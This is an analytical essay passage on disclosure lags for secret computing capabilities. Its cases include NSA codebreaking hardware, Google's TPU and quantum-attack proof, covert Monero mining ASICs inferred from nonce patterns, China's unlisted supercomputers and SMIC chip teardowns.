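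The leaked documents also describe a system for decrypting VPN traffic on a large scale. It needed the opening messages from both sides of a connection, which an attack on Diffie-Hellman would require but many ways of stealing keys would not. The Logjam paper concluded that the documents were "consistent with" a break of 1024-bit primes. That wording is about right, because no leaked document describes the machine and the agency could also have obtained keys from badly protected routers. The estimate shows that users should have stopped relying on 1024-bit primes, whether or not the NSA had built the machine.

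If the machine existed, the NSA was ahead because it had more money, not because it knew more. Academics had already published the method, and the team's cost estimate assumed chips that outside designers had already sketched. No university could spend a few hundred million dollars to confirm the calculation, so published work described the design principle but no working machine.

### WindsorGreen

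In December 2016, a security researcher found hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a codebreaking computer, on a New York University backup drive that anyone could open without a password. IBM was developing the machine with the US Department of Defense and the university. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) described the documents, which date from 2005 to 2012. They don't name the NSA as the customer, but the experts who read them thought it obviously was. The progress estimates implied that the machine would be ready in 2014 at the earliest, so if it arrived on time, its disclosure lag was about three years.

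WindsorGreen was the successor to WindsorBlue, which GCHQ had considered buying. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet reported in April 2014 that Norway's intelligence service was buying a system based on WindsorBlue. Selling a secret machine to allies helps pay for it, but also makes it harder to keep secret.

| | WindsorGreen's chip compared with WindsorBlue's |
|---|---|
| Process node | 32 nanometres instead of 90 |
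| Performance | at least twice |
| Area | half |
| Power | half, as an objective |

These targets are unremarkable for the process. Shrinking a circuit from 90 to 32 nanometres ideally fits about eight times as much circuitry, or (90/32)², into the same area. Twice the performance in half the area is a fourfold gain in performance per unit area, so smaller transistors could account for all of it. Intel began selling processors made on a 32-nanometre process in 2010 and had moved on to 22 nanometres by 2012. In a comment on *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine* (Schneier, 2017), a reader wrote that he had worked on the memory for IBM's custom chips on both of the processes that WindsorBlue and WindsorGreen used. If he was right, the agency was using the same production technology as IBM's other customers.

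Çetin Kaya Koç, director of a cryptography laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, nevertheless told The Intercept that the machine was beyond anything available commercially or to academics. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, thought that for codebreaking it would easily beat every computer on the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, and would be "many orders of magnitude" ahead of the fastest machines he had known about.

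Both statements can be true even if the NSA had no better technology, because the TOP500 ranks general-purpose computers and WindsorGreen's chip was built for one kind of task. Another builder with a similar budget and access to a 32-nanometre process might have matched WindsorGreen within one design cycle.

Huang did not think the machine threatened people who used good encryption. He guessed that it had made brute-force attacks on some algorithms 100 times easier, and called this a pittance compared with the benefit of a longer key. By the usual estimate, a 2048-bit RSA key takes about four billion times as much work to break as a 1024-bit key. An anonymous expert whom The Intercept consulted thought the machine was most likely meant for guessing passwords, which people often choose badly, and that it might also be able to break 1024-bit RSA keys.

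The documents revealed more about the hardware than about its use. Schneier complained that The Intercept had published too few of them to show what key lengths the machine could search, or whether it was meant for ordinary ciphers or for public-key cryptography. More documents appeared online within a month.

### Why methods can stay ahead for longer

On this evidence, the agencies' longest leads were in ideas. Colossus was about two years ahead and Harvest at most 14, probably much less, while differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years before outsiders found it. A machine becomes outdated as the industry's chips improve, but a secret attack remains useful until somebody else finds it or people stop using the vulnerable cipher.

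Secret methods are also harder to detect than secret hardware, because a new attack may need only a few mathematicians. WindsorGreen required IBM, a university and foreign buyers, and somebody at one of these organisations eventually left the documents where a stranger could download them. A new attack can also have a far larger effect than better chips.

But a lead that depends on a secret method can disappear as soon as the method is disclosed. Academics who read a two-page description of differential cryptanalysis could have used it the same week, whereas someone who copied every WindsorGreen document would still have needed a chip factory and a large budget to build the computer. This may be why IBM's designers kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for so long, while the existence of big codebreaking computers was fairly common knowledge.

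In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. In January 2014 the Washington Post reported on Snowden documents about the NSA's attempt to build such a computer, as part of a research programme with a budget of about $80 million. Nothing in the documents suggested that the agency was ahead of university laboratories, and it seems to have considered itself level with the best European ones. Building one poses hard problems in physics and engineering, and $80 million is a small sum for a large hardware project. A much bigger programme could have existed elsewhere in the government, but its physicists would have had to stop publishing, and colleagues would probably have noticed.

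### Proving a result without publishing it

In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers announced a more efficient version of Shor's attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. They declined to publish the design but gave outsiders a way to check the claim. No quantum computer is yet large enough to run the attack. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue that progress has made it prudent to stop publishing the details of such attacks. They also thought that users needed to know how close the danger was, and that unsupported numbers could damage confidence in a currency.

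The resources needed for a quantum attack depend mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time. Babbush and colleagues claimed an attack with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for speed had needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that the new attack could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the error-prone components used to make logical qubits.

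Google supported these figures with the kind of proof that had bored the NSA's visitor to Eurocrypt. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program added two secret numbers and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google kept its circuit secret, which is the list of operations that a quantum computer would carry out.

The circuit performs one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. Google wrote a public program that runs such a circuit on 9,024 random test cases, checks every answer and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit consists mostly of conventional arithmetic. The program uses a hash function to derive the test cases from the circuit itself, so nobody can pick easy ones. Other software then produces a short proof that the program finished without finding an error. Anyone can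 verify the proof, but they learn only the circuit's digital fingerprint and upper limits on its size.

The version with fewer qubits uses up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates for each addition, plus about 200,000 for looking up numbers in a table. The attack needs 28 additions at up to about 2.9 million gates each, or about 81 million in total, which is within the announced 90 million.

The test is strict enough for its purpose. A circuit that gave wrong answers in 1 percent of cases would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed in 0.1 percent of cases would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so a cheat could keep making small changes to the circuit until one version passed. But the cheat would gain little, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors.

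The proof's software was weaker than its mathematics. The security company Trail of Bits showed in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had exploited mistakes in Google's checking program to produce a false proof. The program accepted a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. Google corrected the mistakes, and its scientific claim was unaffected, but until then a reader could not have distinguished the false proof from a real improvement. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust that the checking program measures what it is supposed to measure.

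In June 2026, Schrottenloher (2026) provided better confirmation of Google's claim by publishing his own circuit, with its code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. His circuit needs about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. Google's claim was therefore realistic, and Google stayed ahead of the open literature for a little over two months after announcing it. Its full lead also includes the time it had the circuit before the announcement.

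The announcement may have shortened the lead. Babbush and colleagues had described the general structure of the attack, and other researchers now knew what size of circuit was possible. Schrottenloher combined that structure with published work on the most computationally demanding part of the calculation. An organisation that wants to keep a lead would do better to say nothing, as the NSA presumably would. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore useful mainly for checking claims by people who want to be believed.

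Google's proof also covers only a design. It shows that the company knows how to arrange the operations, but not whether it has a large quantum computer. The owner of a secret codebreaking machine could prove that it worked by solving a public challenge, as EFF did with its own machine in 1998, but that would reveal that the machine existed.

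## Company accelerators and secret mining chips since 2013

Google kept its first AI accelerator, the TPU, secret for a year, long before it withheld its quantum circuit. It began using the chip in its data centres in the spring of 2015, announced it in 2016 and published a detailed paper in 2017. These disclosures make it possible to compare what outsiders believed in the meantime with what Google had.

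### Why Google built the TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for their data centres since 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would benefit could run virtually for free on the spare capacity of ordinary computers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that a projection changed the engineers' minds in 2013. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech.

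Google's engineers wanted a chip for inference, which means running an already trained neural network. They bought GPUs for training. They first tried FPGAs for inference but found that these could not compete with GPUs, so they designed an ASIC, aiming for ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money. Getting from design to use in the data centres took 15 months. According to Google, the first chips went into service without any corrections to the design.

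### A grid of 65,536 multipliers

Neural networks mostly compute weighted sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons needs 256 × 256, or 65,536, multiplications for each set of inputs, and the TPU has that many multipliers, arranged in a square grid.

Each multiplier holds one weight. Inputs enter the grid from the left and move one place to the right at every clock tick, while running totals move down. For example, suppose a two-by-two grid holds the weights 2 and 3 in its left column and 1 and 5 in its right column, and the inputs are 4 and 6.

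| Tick | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | |
| 2 | 8 + 6 × 3 = 26 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 3 | | 4 + 6 × 5 = 34 |

The two neurons' sums, 26 and 34, come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from memory only once, and every multiplier in the row uses it. This saves energy, because reading from a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. The TPU saves more energy by working with eight-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference.

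The TPU's clock ticks 700 million times per second, and each of its 65,536 multipliers does one multiplication and one addition per tick, for a peak of about 92 trillion operations per second. On six of Google's applications it averaged only 21 trillion, mainly because four of them spent much of their time waiting for weights from memory.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and one of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card, both of which Google was using in 2015. With each application weighted by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Excluding the host server's power, its performance per watt was up to 83 times the CPU's and up to 29 times the GPU's. The TPU and GPU were both made on 28-nanometre processes, so the TPU's advantage over the GPU came from its design rather than better manufacturing.

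The results behind these averages varied widely. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one application and no faster on another. The tests also required an answer within about seven milliseconds, which suited the TPU. Without that limit, its advantage over the GPU on one common application would have fallen from 17 times to about eight. The CPU ran its programs in floating-point arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that using eight-bit arithmetic instead could have reduced the TPU's advantage per watt over the CPU from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

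### What an outsider knew in early 2016

Rumours about Google's chips began at about the same time as the project. In December 2013 PC Perspective (2013) relayed a report that Google wanted to design its own server processors using technology from the British company ARM. Two months later John Doerr, an investor who sat on Google's board, told a chip conference that he knew "for a fact" that Google was working on its own chips. Merritt (2014) reported the remark in *Google Ramps Up Chip Design* and added that Google had hired at least two or three circuit designers, but that the purpose of their work was unclear.

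Most guesses about the purpose were wrong, or at least concerned other chips. In October 2014 the website SemiAccurate claimed to have details of one of Google's "top secret silicon projects" and filed the story under networking. In the autumn of 2015, Business Insider found a job advertisement for chip designers from the team behind Google's Pixel devices and concluded that Google was imitating Apple. Merritt had also named an engineer, Partha Ranganathan, who had moved to Google from Hewlett-Packard. His hiring was a real clue, but probably to a different chip, since he isn't among the 75 or so people who signed the TPU paper but was the lead author of a 2021 paper on Google's hardware for processing video.

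Patent applications could not have revealed the TPU to outsiders before July 2016 either. Google filed at least six during 2015, but the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing.

Someone who reasoned from published engineering would have done better. The idea of pushing data through a grid of multipliers dates from about 1980, and companies had been making chips for neural networks for 25 years. Microsoft had described Catapult, a system of FPGAs for its data centres, in 2014. An engineer in early 2016 could therefore have calculated that a chip like the TPU was possible, much as Wiener had done for a DES machine, and reasonably guessed that Google would want one.

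But the published machines were a poor guide to the TPU's speed. In 2015 Microsoft reported that Catapult ran image-recognition networks 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server. The TPU ran its image networks 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat newer CPU. The comparison is rough, as Jouppi and colleagues admit, but the gap is too large to be a measurement artifact. Outsiders would also have misjudged what the TPU was used for. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading conference in 2016 dealt with image networks, which made up only about 5 percent of the work on Google's TPUs.

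The clearest public error concerned AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that played the board game Go. When it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reported that it ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. But DeepMind had published those figures in January for an earlier version. The version that beat Lee used TPUs, which Google did not mention at the time, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google's new chip a game changer for AI?* pointed out in May. Silver and Hassabis disclosed the number of TPUs, 48, in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), 19 months after the match.

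Silver and Hassabis also give the rated power of both versions, a little over 40,000 watts for the 176 GPUs and about 10,000 for the 48 TPUs. These totals almost exactly match the K80 and TPU servers in the 2017 paper, which come to 230 and 215 watts per chip. If the GPUs were K80s, their combined peak was about 490 trillion operations per second, compared with 4,400 trillion for the TPUs. An outsider who relied on the published hardware would have put the accelerators' power four times too high and their peak speed nine times too low, although the TPU's eight-bit operations are simpler than the GPU's.

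### The length of Google's lead

On 18 May 2016, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) announced that Google had been using TPUs for more than a year. The slides of a later talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, date the start of the project to 2014 and the chip's first use to 15 months later. If both statements are exact, the project began in January or February 2014, within weeks of Doerr's remark, and Google first used the TPU in April or May 2015, 12 or 13 months before announcing it.

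The announcement contained few technical details. Two days later, Ho (2016), in *Google's Tensor Processing Unit*, was still wondering what kind of instructions the chip could carry out. Jouppi (2017) introduced the full paper on 5 April 2017 in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. If only a technical description counts as disclosure, the lag was about two years.

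When he announced the TPU, Jouppi equated its gain in performance per watt with a jump of about seven years into the future. That overstates the lead, because competitors could also build specialized hardware. In September 2018 Nvidia announced the T4, a GPU with a peak of 130 trillion eight-bit operations per second at 70 watts, compared with the TPU's 92 trillion at 75 watts. If no other chip had reached that combination of speed and power sooner, the TPU's lead was about three years and four months. Nvidia's earlier P40 had half the TPU's peak speed and needed 250 watts.

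### When customers can rent the chip

Google announced the second TPU generation and a plan to rent it to customers in May 2017. The *'AI hardware' directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, lists a 2020 paper on Google's training supercomputer, which uses the second and third generations, and a 2023 paper on the fourth.

| TPU generation | First use | Announcement | Technical paper | Lag to announcement | Lag to paper |
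|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | April or May 2015 | May 2016 | April 2017 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Second | 2017 | May 2017 | 2020 | under 5 months | about 3 years |
| Third | 2018 | May 2018 | 2020 | under 5 months | about 2 years |
| Fourth | 2020 | May 2021 | 2023 | 5 to 17 months | about 3 years |

Google entered its fourth-generation chip in a public benchmark in July 2020, before announcing it, so the chip was secret for less time than the lag to the announcement suggests.

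Announcements have since begun to come before general availability. Google announced its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, in May 2024 and its seventh, Ironwood, in April 2025, each about seven months before all its cloud customers could rent it. A company that wants customers to reserve capacity has to tell them about the chip early. Those customers need to know the chip's speed, memory and price, but not how its circuits work, so the company can still wait years to publish a full technical paper.

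Renting out a chip also doesn't reveal how many the company has made. TechInsights, an outside firm, estimated in *Google is the third-largest designer of data center processors as of 2023* that Google was close to Intel and AMD in market share, although Google had never sold a chip. Since then, customers have disclosed some quantities. The AI company Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs.

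Companies now announce even accelerators they use only in their own data centres. Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, when the chip was already running in Iowa, and published its 3-nanometre process node, memory and peak speed the same day. Cloud companies compete to show customers and investors that they can supply computing power cheaply, so they gain less from keeping a chip secret than Google did in 2015. Journalists also watch these projects more closely. By July 2026 The Information had reported that Google was planning a chip called "Frozen" to run its AI models much more efficiently.

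D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, published even earlier. Its computer Anton simulates the movements of proteins and other molecules. The laboratory described the design at a conference in June 2007, more than a year before the first machine, with 512 identical ASICs, was working in late 2008, so the disclosure lag was negative. Anton was still roughly a hundred times as fast at this work as the general-purpose supercomputers of its day. Publishing the design did little to reduce that lead, because a competitor would have needed to develop its own chips for a task with few paying customers. Google had more to lose from publishing in 2015, since its competitors ran similar services and could have used a similar chip.

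### Secret chips for mining Monero

Google could run its TPUs without showing anyone the results of individual calculations. Cryptocurrency miners, however, earn money only by publishing their results, so a secret mining chip leaves traces in a public ledger.

Monero is a cryptocurrency that conceals who pays whom. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to its ledger. A miner puts a number called a nonce into a block and runs the block through a hash function, which turns it into an apparently random number. If the result is above a target, the miner tries another nonce. The first miner to get a low enough result earns a reward, and the winning nonce stays in the ledger. Each of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible nonces is equally likely to win, so the winning ones should be spread evenly if miners choose nonces at random.

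Monero's community wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary computers. After the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain and others announced ASICs for Monero in early 2018, the developers changed the hash function in April. ASICs with the old function built into their circuits could not calculate the new one.

Few people suspected how many ASICs were already in use. According to a HackerNoon article about the 2018 change, 77 percent of Monero's computing power came from unknown sources. The article listed miners in unidentified groups and networks of hijacked computers as possible sources, and said that people had usually thought secret ASICs unlikely.

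When Monero changed its hash function, the network's rate fell 85 percent, from 1,030 million hashes per second to 158 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Analysis Suggests that 85 Percent of Monero Network is Dominated by ASICs*. Within three days it had risen to about 480 million.

The fall alone doesn't prove that ASICs had done 85 percent of the mining, since some owners of ordinary computers may have been slow to install the new software. The ASICs' share was about 53 percent if everyone who appeared in those three days had been slow to update, and 85 percent if they had all quit earlier because ASICs made mining unprofitable, then returned. CryptoSlate favours the second explanation. It seems likely to account for much of the recovery, because mining had suddenly become profitable again.

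### Estimating a hidden share from nonces

The winning nonces provide a separate estimate. Suppose that hidden machines do a share p of the mining and that their winning nonces fall in a certain marked range with probability q. Other miners choose evenly, so theirs fall in the range with probability w, which is its width as a share of all possible nonces. The fraction of all winning nonces in the range is then

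f = p × q + (1 − p) × w

and solving for p gives

p = (f − w) / (q − w)

In an invented example, the range covers 20 percent of the possible nonces and contains 54 percent of the winning ones. If 60 percent of the hidden machines' winning nonces fall in that range, those machines' share of all winning nonces is (0.54 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 85 percent.

Chance has little effect on this result. Monero adds about 720 blocks per day, so one day's nonces would give the share with a standard error of about five percentage points, and a month's nonces would reduce that to less than one. Not knowing q is a much bigger problem. If the hidden machines' nonces fall in the range 80 percent of the time, the same data give a share of only 57 percent. An analyst who knows nothing about q can set it to 1, the highest possible value, which gives a minimum share of 42.5 percent.

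Ordinary miners do not choose nonces evenly either. Many programs count up from zero, so low nonces win more often. According to CryptoSlate, an analyst using the name MoneroCrusher believed that the makers of the ASICs in use before April 2018 had imitated an existing nonce pattern to hide the machines. But the machines won so many blocks that the range they used most stood out, and the excess of winning nonces in that range disappeared when the mining function changed.

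He found another change at the end of December 2018. The new machines seemed to choose nonces at random, unlike ordinary miners, whose choices were uneven. The formula still works if the two groups exchange roles. For example, if ordinary miners land in a low range 50 percent of the time, the range covers 20 percent of the possible nonces, and the fraction of winning nonces in it has fallen to 24.5 percent, then the random machines' share is (0.50 − 0.245) / (0.50 − 0.20), again 85 percent. This calculation requires a record of what ordinary miners did before the machines arrived, and it assumes that those who remain still behave the same way.

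MoneroCrusher published an estimate on 7 February 2019 that about 5,400 ASICs were doing 85.2 percent of the mining (CriptoNoticias, 2019). The network's rate had risen to 810 million hashes per second, so each machine would have done about 128,000. He probably guessed that speed, which makes the number of machines less reliable than their share. Ordinary miners would have supplied only 120 million hashes per second. The whole network had been doing between 230 and 320 million in late December, so the estimate implies that many ordinary miners had already left. The December range depends on how one reads his statement that the rate had increased "255%".

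The developers changed the function again in March 2019, and the network's rate fell by about 70 percent. The estimate was 85.2 percent, but ordinary miners who came back quickly would have made the fall look smaller, as in 2018. The estimate was therefore about right, although its decimal place was not justified.

Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2019) later compared the nonces with three changes to Monero's function. Mining became less competitive after all three changes, and two of them also ended a nonce pattern that had first appeared when competition was rising sharply. This combination would be hard to explain without special-purpose machines, because changing the function does not affect how an ordinary miner's program picks nonces.

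A pattern without such a test is weaker evidence. Bitcoin's winning nonces also avoid certain narrow bands, and Coin Metrics reports that nobody had found a clear explanation. BitMEX's *The Mystery Of The Bitcoin Nonce Pattern* cites an analysis that linked much of the pattern to Antpool, a large group of miners. The cause could therefore have been either the group's software or its chips.

Coin Metrics also found possible signs of an unannounced ASIC for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. Bitmain announced its first Ethereum ASIC in April 2018, with deliveries from 16 July. Bit 41 of the winning nonces had been 1 about half the time until mid-March, when it became 0 more often. On 16 July its average fell much further, but only in two large mining groups run from China. The July change fits the first deliveries well. The March change could mean someone was using the machines before the announcement,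 but it affected all five of the largest groups, so other explanations remain possible.

Mining groups and chipmakers can defeat this method if they know about it. Machines that copied the ordinary distribution exactly would make q equal to the rate for everyone else, and the formula would divide by zero. Those machines would still add to the network's total rate and stop when the rules changed. The method works best when the analyst can measure q directly on a machine that somebody has bought. Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce* did this for Bitcoin, using data from real ASICs to estimate each major model's share of the mining. Buyers can also open a mining chip, and opening one made for Bitcoin later showed that a Chinese factory had a 7-nanometre process.

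## China's unlisted supercomputers and undisclosed chips since 2021

Around 2021, China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to the TOP500 ranking. Outsiders still learned much about these machines because the scientists who used them kept publishing their results. Chinese chip designers also became less willing to say which factory made their chips, but anyone who could buy a chip could open it and examine it.

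### What the TOP500 leaves out

The TOP500 has appeared twice a year since 1993. To enter a machine, its operator runs a test called Linpack and submits the result, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. The test is to solve n linear equations with n unknowns, which takes about 2n³/3 operations. If the computer needs t seconds,

speed = 2n³ / (3t)

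A computer that solves ten million equations in 303 seconds does about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, a rate of 2.2 exaflops. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops.

Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for many simulations, but AI models mostly use numbers with 16 bits or fewer, so the owners of AI data centres have little reason to run the test. In November 2026, 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to AI data centres taking most of the new hardware. The 500 listed machines together reached 19.57 exaflops.

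Data Center Dynamics counted 134 Chinese systems on an earlier TOP500 list. By November 2026 there were 18, compared with 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The count could have fallen without China switching off any computers, because faster machines push the slowest ones off the list, and a country that submits nothing new gradually disappears from it.

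In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions to the TOP500 list had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* links the halt to American export restrictions on Chinese supercomputing organisations. It also reports that Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, that they were not allowed to submit.

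China's own ranking of its 100 fastest computers disclosed little. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* reproduces entries that identify the owner only as "Server Provider" and the hardware only as a mixture of CPUs and GPUs. The list's combined performance rose from 1.398 exaflops in 2023 to 1.406 in 2024. That 0.6 percent increase is hard to believe given how fast China was building computers, so the list probably omitted the new machines.

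### Exascale machines in prize papers

The Gordon Bell Prize is a yearly award for achievements in high-performance computing. Entrants have to describe their computer and show how fast their program ran on it. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* was a 2021 entry that simulated a quantum computer on a new Sunway supercomputer, usually called OceanLight.

According to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), each OceanLight chip has 390 cores, arranged in six groups that each have one managing core and 64 computing cores. The largest run used 107,520 chips, or 41,932,800 cores.

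A reader could compare these numbers with those of TaihuLight, an older Sunway machine that China had submitted to the TOP500. TaihuLight has 10,649,600 cores and a peak of 125 petaflops, or about 11.8 billion operations per second per core. At that speed per core, OceanLight would have peaked at only 0.49 exaflops. Data Center Dynamics cites David Kahaner, who follows Asian computing, as putting OceanLight at about 1.3 exaflops peak and 1.05 sustained. The new cores must therefore have been about 2.6 times as fast as the old ones, which a reader could not have inferred from the core count. But the simulation itself ran at 1.2 exaflops with 32-bit numbers, so the machine was clearly *exascale*, meaning able to reach an exaflop.

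The paper also revealed a weakness in the chip, which can read only 307 gigabytes per second from its memory. At Kahaner's figure for peak speed, each chip does about 12 trillion operations per second, so it has to do more than 300 operations on every 64-bit number it fetches to avoid waiting for data. Linpack reuses its numbers often enough for that, but many scientific programs do not.

Papers by other users give more details. *2¹²⁹⁶ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) describes the chip as an upgraded version of the one in TaihuLight and reports better software for AI. *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022) says that the cores within a group can exchange more than 800 gigabytes per second.

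Data Center Dynamics dates OceanLight to 2021, and the quantum paper appeared that October, so the disclosure lag was less than ten months. Frontier, the first American exascale machine, entered the TOP500 in mid-2022. OceanLight therefore led by about a year. Western readers had learned of the Soviet M-10 in much the same way, but only after about six years.

Outsiders knew less about Tianhe-3, an exascale machine in Tianjin. Kahaner put it at 1.7 exaflops peak and 1.3 sustained. It too had appeared in an entry for the prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*. The third machine had not appeared in any entry, and outsiders knew little more than that it probably existed.

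### LineShine

In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list for the first time and took first place. It reached 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Engadget's *China takes back top spot in latest supercomputer ranking* relays one explanation for the change of policy, that LineShine's designers felt free to submit it because they had used no public money. Tom's Hardware suggests another, that the machine runs on Chinese chips, so disclosing it doesn't expose a foreign supplier that Washington could cut off.

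Even after the submission, TOP500 (2026) noted in November that "No other big system from China was reported", so OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still unlisted.

LineShine's TOP500 entry is detailed enough to check for consistency. Tom's Hardware describes 20,480 nodes with two chips each, or 40,960 chips, but the TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores at 304 per chip, which makes exactly 45,360 chips. The listed peak of 2.736 exaflops confirms the higher count. At 1.55 billion clock cycles per second, 13,789,440 cores reach that peak if each does 128 operations per cycle, a normal number for a processor. With 40,960 chips, each core would have to do about 142, which would be unusual. The node count therefore probably describes an earlier plan or only part of the machine.

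Nobody outside the project seems to know who made LineShine's chip. Tom's Hardware reports that one research firm attributes the design to Huawei, and that the most likely manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The machine's efficiency isn't enough to identify the manufacturing process either, because a lean design on an older process could explain it. LineShine delivers 52 billion calculations per second per watt, compared with about 55 billion for Frontier, whose accelerators are made on a 6-nanometre process.

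Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that experts did not regard the ranking as proof of leadership in AI. LineShine came fourth in a version of Linpack that allows lower-precision arithmetic. It ran only 3.6 times as fast as it had in the standard test, while El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast as it had in the standard test.

### How a teardown identifies a factory

Outsiders cannot open a chip inside a national supercomputing centre, but they can more easily obtain a phone or a mining machine and examine its chip in stages.

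The analysts X-ray the package to see how many dies, or separate pieces of silicon, it contains. They dissolve the packaging and photograph the top of each die, where the designers have often left initials or a part number. These markings may identify the company that designed the chip, but usually not the factory that made it. They then strip away the metal layers and photograph the transistors underneath, which shows how the designers divided up the chip. To identify the factory, they cut through the die and measure its smallest features with an electron microscope. TechInsights' *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*, a report on a Bitcoin-mining chip, contains X-rays, die photographs and the measured dimensions.

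Three distances matter most. The fin pitch is the spacing of the thin silicon ridges from which the transistors are built. The gate pitch is the spacing between the transistors' switches, and the metal pitch is the spacing between the wires just above them. The "7" in a 7-nanometre process doesn't correspond to any of these distances, so analysts compare a chip with others whose factory they already know and look for a matching combination of spacings, materials and layers.

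The process node can still be disputed, as the MinerVa chip shows. In 2022 TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have made the chip with 7-nanometre technology. But Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that its gates and wires were spaced like those in the 10-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and that its fins were even further apart.

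The spacings do not determine density alone. Designers assemble a chip from small standard blocks, and the area of a block is roughly

area = gate pitch × number of gates × metal pitch × number of wire tracks

Designers can fit 25 percent more blocks into the same area by reducing the height of each block from 7.5 wire tracks to 6 while keeping the spacings the same, so a process with 10-nanometre spacings can approach 7-nanometre density. After further measurements, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm* reported similarities with TSMC's 7-nanometre process and kept the 7-nanometre label.

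A mining chip was probably a sensible first product. It repeats one small circuit many times, so it can still be useful if some copies are faulty. It also contains little memory, so it did not show whether SMIC could make a complete processor. TechInsights had said that the chip might be a step towards a "true 7nm process" with dense memory as well as logic.

The chip had been shipping since July 2021, about a year before the teardown, according to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. Clarke objected in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had fully expected it, since they had long known that customers were sending finished designs to SMIC for this process. The general public therefore learned of the chip about a year late, while specialists would have been surprised only by the details.

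### What was inside Huawei's products

Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone at the end of August 2023 without explaining where the processor came from. TechInsights opened one within days and found that SMIC had made the processor on a second version of its 7-nanometre process. This was much stronger evidence that SMIC had a usable process than the mining chip was, because a phone processor needs fast logic and a lot of memory, and SMIC would have to make millions of working copies.

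The findings on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, by contrast, revealed a hidden dependence on foreign suppliers. In October 2024 TechInsights found that a die in an Ascend 910B came from TSMC, even though American rules had prevented TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently sold the dies to another customer. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. An outsider who had counted every Ascend as a product of SMIC would therefore have overestimated China's own manufacturing.

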